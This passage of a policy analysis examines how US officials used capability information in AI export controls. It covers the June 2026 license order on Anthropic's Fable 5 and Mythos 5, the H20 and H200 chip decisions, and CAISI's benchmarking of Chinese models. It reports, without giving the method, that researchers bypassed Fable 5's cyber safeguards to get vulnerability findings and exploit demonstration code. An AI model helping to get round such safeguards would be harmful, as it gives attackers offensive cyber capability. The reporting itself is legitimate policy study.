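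Officials told companies more about the framework in August, but the White House kept the text private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art." The government therefore gets its earliest and fullest information about closed models, which their developers could still withhold, and has to learn about open-weight models some other way.

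Outsiders will find it even harder than in 2025 to check whether a control follows from the test results. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the same officials set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch their mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centers as independent assessors. These centers could review classified results without publishing them.

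Very little in the public rules would stop officials from using this information for export control. The confidentiality clause of the Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of companies' answers but not BIS's own use of them, and BIS noted in 2024 that most of its industry surveys already included questions about export controls. The Trade Secrets Act similarly punishes officials who disclose a company's secrets without authority. NIST's announcement of the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned no bar on passing findings to BIS, which is in the same department. The 2026 framework might contain such a bar, but its text is not public.

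Under Executive Order 14409, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance system. This clause does not remove the licensing authority that BIS already has under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Developers have a reason to be careful about what they volunteer to the government. A company that shows officials an alarming result may get help with its defenses, or an export restriction that competitors that disclosed less avoid. The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models less than two weeks after the president signed the order.

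## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The diffusion rule's threshold predated any government test that might have justified it. The June 2026 order is a much better case for judging whether officials restrict a model because of something they have learned about it. The order named two models, and the Commerce Department issued it about a day after Amazon told the government about a flaw in one of them.

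### From release to restriction and back

Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocks many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

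On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat," with no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick's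 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including any Anthropic employee who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters count cited in The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. On June 30 the Commerce Department removed the requirement for both models, and Anthropic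 put Fable 5 back on sale the next day.

### What the government knew about the models

Officials had known for months that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, partly because Anthropic had said so. In April the company limited an earlier version to around 40 organizations, saying its offensive abilities were too dangerous for a wider release. One of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), according to a source quoted in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The government could therefore judge the model's abilities from first-hand experience instead of relying on Anthropic's claims.

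On June 11, the day Amazon contacted the government, The Economist reported that Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had relayed a remark about Mythos by the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. In the version that spread online, Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, a commentary on the affair, attributes this version to a series of misunderstandings about a test exercise. It still considers the underlying result important, but says that some people inside the government also got carried away. If so, some officials may have had an exaggerated idea of the capabilities that the safeguards restricted when they heard about Amazon's discovery.

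Amazon's report instead concerned whether Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government then approved the release, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A source close to the company told Axios only that the government did not object. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and approval would be much more awkward for the administration than not objecting.

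It is less clear who checked Amazon's finding before the letter went out. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to audit it, and that the agency concluded someone could remove the safeguards. The NSA would have had less than a day, which is long enough to confirm that a bypass works but probably not to measure how much of Mythos 5's ability it unlocks.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, the government's model-testing body. He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but this does not establish that CAISI had assessed this bypass by June 12.

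CAISI later tested the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined both the original set and an improved one, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Anthropic had an interest in publicizing that opinion, but if the report is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly made the order necessary.

### How serious was the bypass?

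Anthropic argued from the start that the vulnerabilities Amazon had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After two weeks of tests, the company reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models.

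If a Chinese model can do everything Amazon got Fable 5 to do, an export control that keeps Fable 5 from Chinese users does not deny them any of those capabilities.

The comparison is limited, however, because Amazon's examples show only the least that the bypass could unlock. The method might also work on harder tasks, and showing that weaker models can do the easy ones does not rule this out. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5. It says it had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's researchers had got into this margin without reaching anything dangerous.

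Anthropic distinguishes such a minor bypass from a narrow harmful one, which unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and from a universal one, which unlocks a class of them. Nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5 by June 30, though Anthropic had warned at the release that somebody probably would eventually. The company also said that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt new releases by every frontier developer.

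David Sacks, who was still advising the White House on AI, gave the administration's side. He said a trusted partner had got through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the administration issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon," quoted in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

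Independent specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that defenders need models that answer them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it." Although many of their companies had a commercial interest in getting the models back, the signers also knew the subject.

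Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how to judge a bypass, and the letter set out no standard of its own. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score close to zero on the first criterion.

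### Suspected Chinese access

The administration had another complaint besides the bypass. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Mythos was available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic had not yet released either of the models in the order. Officials were therefore already considering export controls when Amazon called.

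*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor, which published the story, could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

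The foreign entity may have been SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that had access through Project Glasswing. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, considers SK Telecom's access nearly certain but calls it highly questionable to describe the company as linked to China. It puts the chance that a substantively China-linked entity obtained meaningful access at roughly 20%, though a forecast is not evidence about what happened. FutureSearch rightly separates two questions that the White House's description combines: who had the model, and whether that company really gave Beijing a way to get it.

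### A license requirement by letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

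One of the two legal provisions the letter relied on was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS restrict exports that might serve military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in such countries might deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce then applied the restriction to foreigners from every country, and notes that the letter did not say which intelligence uses the models made possible.

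In January 2025, BIS argued that a user anywhere might pass model weights on. It could defend the June 2026 order the same way, but the argument is stronger for weights, because a developer can't recall a copy. If a customer in Canada lets a Russian agency use an account, Anthropic can cut off access.

The other provision comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members (two from each party) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the act. Kessler later said that the order had not gone through interagency review and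 did not need to, because "is informed" letters do not require the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments. His explanation describes how BIS usually handles such letters, but it does not settle whether the 2018 act required more in this case.

More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and people who type questions into Fable 5 never see its weights, architecture or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

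The government had at least two possible replies. One was that foreign developers might eventually get much of what the weights contain through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this by comparing the weights to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not count giving that version to a foreigner as a deemed export.

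Rozenshtein raises the other possibility, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks. But the order would also have blocked harmless uses, such as a foreign student asking Fable 5 about French grammar. To defend so broad a ban on this theory, the Commerce Department would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

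Anthropic could have read the letter narrowly, as a limit on moving the weights, and kept the service running, but that would have been a big risk. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," and officials had already told the company they wanted the models offline. A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on June 23, but the Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

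### Why the dormant weight control was no help

ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights, seems to have played no part in the order, since neither provision cited in the letter depends on it. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Commerce Department was unlikely to use the entry because BIS had rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025. In fact, BIS had only announced the rescission, and the entry was still on the control list in June 2026. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with more than 10^26 operations, which is likely but which the company has not disclosed, the model's weights may formally have been subject to a license requirement all along.

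Enforcing the entry would still have done nothing about Amazon's finding:

| | ECCN 4E091 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Sending the weights abroad | The models themselves, which Anthropic took to include all foreign use |
| How a model came under it | Training compute | A letter naming the model |
| Customers using an app or API | Unaffected | Cut off |
| Companies in close allies | No license, if storage was secure | License required |
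| The developer's own foreign staff | Exempt if permanent employees | License required |
| Terms | Published in the regulations | Private until the press obtained the letter |

The diffusion rule was meant to keep models under their developers' supervision. The June 2026 order responded to a different danger. Anthropic kept the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 weights on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled, but the government complained that Anthropic's supervision had failed.

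The order also shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards, because it covered the company's foreign employees. The 2025 rule avoided this perverse effect.

### Explaining the order

The simplest explanation is that officials learned of a security problem and acted on it. The timing fits this explanation, and so does the way the order ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests, and the government then lifted the restriction.

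The scope of the order fits this explanation badly. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design. The suspicion about China explains the Mythos 5 restriction better than Amazon's report does. A ban based on nationality would also have left an American criminal free to use the bypass. Officials may have chosen export law simply because it was quick. It gave them no obvious power to recall a product inside the United States, but a ban on foreign users had the same effect because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

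Critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms allowing the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic objected to their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and was fighting the designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the June order by writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery."

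Sacks denied any connection, and the government's behavior somewhat supports his denial. The NSA was using Mythos while the Pentagon was shunning Anthropic, its developer, and officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to relent after 18 days.

The dispute may have mattered indirectly. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the administration and Anthropic seemed to "speak in different languages." A senior official complained that the company's "recklessness" in handling the flaw had damaged trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Fixing the flaw took about two weeks, so on June 12 Anthropic could only offer to withdraw Fable 5 or promise that the risk was small. Officials on better terms with the company might have accepted the promise.

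A third view is that the administration was improvising a licensing system. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order for voluntary testing that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the government for bypassing that framework and using the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had." One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime." This view describes the order's effect better than the officials' motives, since nothing suggests that they had planned such a system before Amazon called.

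The June 2026 order is the best documented case of capability information leading to an export control. Nobody can show as clear a link for the threshold of 10^26 operations. What officials had known about Mythos since the spring probably mattered most, because it made them unwilling to tolerate even a small gap in the safeguards. Amazon's report determined when they acted, but it could not have justified so broad an order by itself. CAISI's later opinion suggests that a slower review might have ended in a request for a patch.

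### What Anthropic promised

The order also produced information for the government. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases." According to Cyber Security News, the June 30 letter gave the company's commitments as the basis for lifting the controls. These included looking for and reporting security risks, agreeing on release procedures for current and future models, and disclosing malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

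Anthropic published its own, fuller version:

- Designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
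- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of these promises continued nearly two years of cooperation on testing. Anthropic presents all of them as partnership, but it made them while two of its most important products were off the market, and the government can reimpose the restriction if it is dissatisfied. Here, officials used a control to get better information about future models, which the usual account, in which they learn about a model and then control it, leaves out.

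It is uncertain whether the government will get better information. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. Anthropic had briefed officials, submitted Fable 5 for testing and told them the release date, and it still lost the model within days. On the other hand, the decisive report came from Amazon, so a developer that keeps quiet about a flaw now risks having a partner or competitor report it first.

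### Allies without access

The diffusion rule had put Britain and France in its favored group, but the June order treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence agency. Al Carns, a member of the British Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Britain received no exemption, although its AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards.

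European politicians concluded that their countries should depend less on American models. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the episode a "wake-up call." Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it before the G7 summit as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology.

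The partial release of June 26 did little for allied organizations that had used Mythos to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic describes the organizations that regained Mythos 5 that day as American, and on June 30 it was still working with the government to restore the model to international partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance at a pivotal time.

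When the Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule in 2025, one reason it gave was that the rule offended countries in the second tier. For 18 days, the June 2026 order applied the same restrictions to every ally as to China.

### Other developers

The day after the order, an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official said any future model at that level would have to go through the government before release so that agencies could first strengthen their own defenses. OpenAI was the next developer affected. At the government's request, it limited the June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

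Officials wanted both OpenAI and Anthropic to release their most capable models to vetted users first, which is some evidence that the administration was not interested only in Anthropic. However, they made a request to OpenAI, whereas they had issued an order to Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had just watched its main competitor lose two products overnight and had good reason to agree to whatever officials asked.

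The official's standard is also very different from a compute threshold because it refers to what a model can do, as critics of the 10^26 figure had wanted. But the government has not published a definition of "Mythos level" or named the tests that would establish it. Developers could determine in advance whether ECCN 4E091 applied by calculating their training operations, but they have no such way to determine whether a model meets a standard based on an unpublished comparison to a competitor's model.

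Investors also noticed the risk. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their most advanced models worldwide. If officials can stop those sales by letter, a developer has a strong financial reason to clear each release with them first, even though the testing program is voluntary.

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government had any authority to make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that bypassed the voluntary process, and that the industry now knew this.

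## Whether chip controls follow estimates of the American lead

The June 2026 order began with a report about one company's safeguards. American chip controls are older and much broader, and officials have usually defended them as a way to protect the American lead over China. If capability information guides these controls, officials should change the limits when their estimate of the lead changes.

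### Two aims for a control

On September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

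Suppose that the best American chip doubles in computing power every two years, from 100 units in 2020 to 800 in 2026. Officials who want to keep China four years behind would let it buy 100-unit chips in 2024 and 200-unit chips in 2026, so the American advantage would stay fourfold. Officials who want the largest possible lead would leave the limit at 100 or lower it, so the advantage would be at least eightfold by 2026 and keep growing.

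Officials who want to hold a fixed lead over China have to keep measuring both sides and adjust the limit on chip exports as the gap changes. Those who want the largest possible lead have much less use for such measurements, because their policy is the same whether China is six months behind or three years. They still need to know whether China can make equally good chips in large numbers, because if it can, a ban costs American companies sales and denies China very little.

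The older policy was less mechanical than a sliding scale suggests. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government used to block exports that were designed or likely to be used for military purposes, or that would impair its ability to stay ahead in commercial technologies with military uses. Sullivan also mentioned a different purpose, saying that restrictions on Russia earlier in 2022 had shown that export controls could be a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. An official with that purpose would want to know how much a control hurts, which is a different question from who is ahead.

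### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Sullivan's speech set out the reasoning behind the new chip policy, but the policy was already under way. The government's restrictions on selling NVIDIA's and AMD's high-end AI chips to China had become public on September 1, before the speech, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. BIS released a general rule on October 7. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

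The October 2022 rule barred China from buying AI chips as capable as NVIDIA's 2020 A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Sullivan had given no figure for the American lead, and officials could set this limit without one, though they had to believe that China could not replace the chips. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal commentary, notes that China had no domestic substitutes of equal quality and that all high-end chips had some connection to the United States. Officials could learn both facts from the chip industry.

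CSIS reported in 2022 that critics of the rule argued it would send American companies' revenue to Chinese chip designers, who had never been able to win customers from NVIDIA. The Trump administration adopted a version of this argument in 2025.

The rule covered powerful chips only if they also had fast connections to other chips, so NVIDIA slowed the connections and kept selling to China. One of the resulting products was the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed connection speed as a condition. Its stated purpose in the Federal Register was to further restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernizing its military.

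The information that mattered in 2023 was therefore about NVIDIA's products rather than how far behind China was. The A100 was no longer NVIDIA's best chip by then, so officials who wanted to keep China a fixed distance behind would have had a reason to raise the export limit. They tightened it instead, as they would if they wanted the largest possible lead.

### Six to 18 months

When the Biden administration presented the diffusion rule in January 2025, a senior White House official told reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Defense One (2025). Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports* attributes the estimate to Sullivan. An official said on the call with reporters that "every minute counts," according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). The official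 feared that if the next administration froze the rule, China would stockpile American hardware and try to set up remote computing in other countries.

The estimate was an argument for haste from an administration with a week left in office. It is hard to see how anyone could have used it to set a limit on chips. If training compute at the frontier grows 4.2 times a year, the Council on Foreign Relations' figure, leads of six and 18 months correspond to

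4.2^0.5 ≈ 2 and 4.2^1.5 ≈ 8.6

times as much training compute. An official who wanted to preserve the lead would not have known whether that meant keeping China at half the American level or at less than an eighth.

The diffusion rule used both aims Sullivan had described. The presumption of denial for Chinese buyers fits the aim of keeping the largest lead. The allocations for vetted data-center operators in the middle group of countries followed a sliding scale, trailing the frontier by about a year. So the part of the rule that depended most on measuring a lead applied to data centers in places like India and Poland.

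### The H20, stopped and released

NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's limits and sold it in China. In April 2025, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*, the Trump administration required licenses for the H20, AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, and apparently did not intend to grant them. China accounted for 13% of NVIDIA's revenue in 2024 and 24% of AMD's. NVIDIA told investors that the government was worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern about how they would be used rather than the size of the American lead.

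That June, Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He added that China was catching up quickly. The same week, David Sacks said China was only three to six months behind in AI, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Sacks was presumably talking about models.

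The administration reversed itself on the H20 in July. Kessler's figure was a reason against doing so, because a country that can make so few chips benefits greatly from buying more. Sacks's figure could support either policy, since someone might conclude from it that the controls weren't working and NVIDIA might as well profit from the sales, or that the race was too close to give China any help.

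Lobbying explains the reversal better. *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs* describes months of lobbying by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who met President Trump in the Oval Office and attended a $1-million-a-seat dinner for a chance to speak with him. The government also asked for 15% of the sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That charge would raise money but do nothing to preserve a lead.

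### The H200 and Huawei's chips

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The evidence that an estimate mattered is stronger for this decision than for any other.

The evidence comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). According to this person, White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as NVIDIA's NVL72, which uses its most advanced Blackwell chips. They had also concluded that Huawei would be able to make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei. They expected that allowing the H200 but holding back newer chips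 would keep American customers 18 months ahead in the chips they could buy, and keep Chinese developers building on American technology.

An 18-month gap is a fixed distance, so the administration had gone back to something like the policy that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

Officials were probably right that the two systems performed about equally. NVIDIA's system has 72 chips and Huawei's has 384. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that opposed the decision, estimated that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. On that estimate, 72 NVIDIA chips do the work of

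72 × 5 = 360

Rep. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, accepted in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system was faster, but objected that it used more than five times as many chips. He argued that a country's total computing power matters far more than the speed of one system (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

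Total computing power depends on how many chips each side can make. If the officials' "a few million" means three million, and each chip has a fifth of the power of NVIDIA's best, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 600,000 NVIDIA chips. The Council expected NVIDIA to make about 6.75 million that year, so even on the officials' estimate Huawei would have produced roughly 9% as much computing power as NVIDIA. The Council's own figure was 4%, assuming that Huawei made two million chips, half of them a weaker new model. It also calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. By these estimates, Huawei could not replace NVIDIA, and the H200 would help China a great deal.

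The officials' finding about CloudMatrix had also been available since April 16, when the research firm SemiAnalysis published a detailed comparison with NVIDIA's system. That same month, the administration stopped sales of the much weaker H20. Since then, the official estimate of Huawei's output had risen from at most 200,000 chips in 2025 to a few million in 2026, which would have required Huawei to increase production at least tenfold in a year. Officials may have had intelligence that supported the new estimate. Moolenaar doubted that Huawei could make the 910C in quantity at all, because important parts of the existing chips had come from Taiwan and South Korea.

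Each estimate also suited the policy at the time. Kessler gave the low estimate to lawmakers who feared that China was catching up despite the chip controls, and the high estimate reached the press as the administration was loosening those controls.

The decision to approve H200 sales had many other motives. Huang had met the president privately a few days earlier. The government would collect 25% of the sales, and Trump said Xi Jinping had responded favorably to the news, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The Express Tribune (2025) described the decision as a compromise between a complete ban, which officials feared would help Huawei, and sales of Blackwell chips, which Trump had refused to allow.

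Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the evidence by January 15, 2026, the day BIS published the rule. Its preamble, in the Federal Register (2026), does not mention Huawei, any estimate of Chinese chips or models, or the 18-month gap. BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with less than 21,000 TPP, the measure of computing power in the export rules, and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. An exporter has to show that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export.

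BIS seems to have fitted the limit to particular products. The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. By AMD's published specifications, the MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

1,307 × 16 ≈ 20,900 TPP

or just under the limit. A calculation that started from Huawei's chips, or from the desired gap, would have been unlikely to end there.

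The limit is also fixed. It covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so an 18-month gap at the start becomes 30 months a year later unless BIS raises the limit. But BIS wrote that its conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing would not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States," a standard that even a one-day American lead would meet.

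Four days after the announcement, Sacks said China was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). The chips eventually began to ship, which the government first confirmed at a House hearing on July 14, 2026, according to Legis1.

### CAISI's measurements of Chinese models

The government has published much better evidence about models than about chips. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese systems. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

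That fits poorly with the administration's view of Huawei ten weeks later. China's models could trail far behind even if its chips were nearly as good as NVIDIA's, but something other than chips would then have to explain most of the gap, and there would be less reason to control chips.

On December 12, four days after the H200 announcement, CAISI (2025) published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the best Chinese model when it was released, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's. It solved 40% of the tasks on one cyber benchmark, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test. CAISI had tested the model in November, so officials could have seen the results before they decided on the H200.

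In 2026 CAISI began to express the gap in months, with a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i and each task *j* a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, had about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The difference multiplies the odds by

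10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

CAISI turns this into a time by finding when the best American model was at the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, so CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions. However, the estimate comes from a department with an interest in American success.

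The size of the lead still depends heavily on what is tested. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The gap was wider on a test of abstract reasoning (46% against 79%) and on a private test of translating software between programming languages (44% against 78%). Mathematics tests this easy for both models cannot show much of a lead. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, and different weights or harder questions would have produced a different estimate of the lead in months.

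A lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as good overall as an American model from roughly six months earlier, and about as good at cyber tasks as one from roughly four months earlier. Yet on a test of writing attacks on software, GLM-5.2 completed only 21% of the possible steps, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The difference was so large because American models had improved quickly in the spring.

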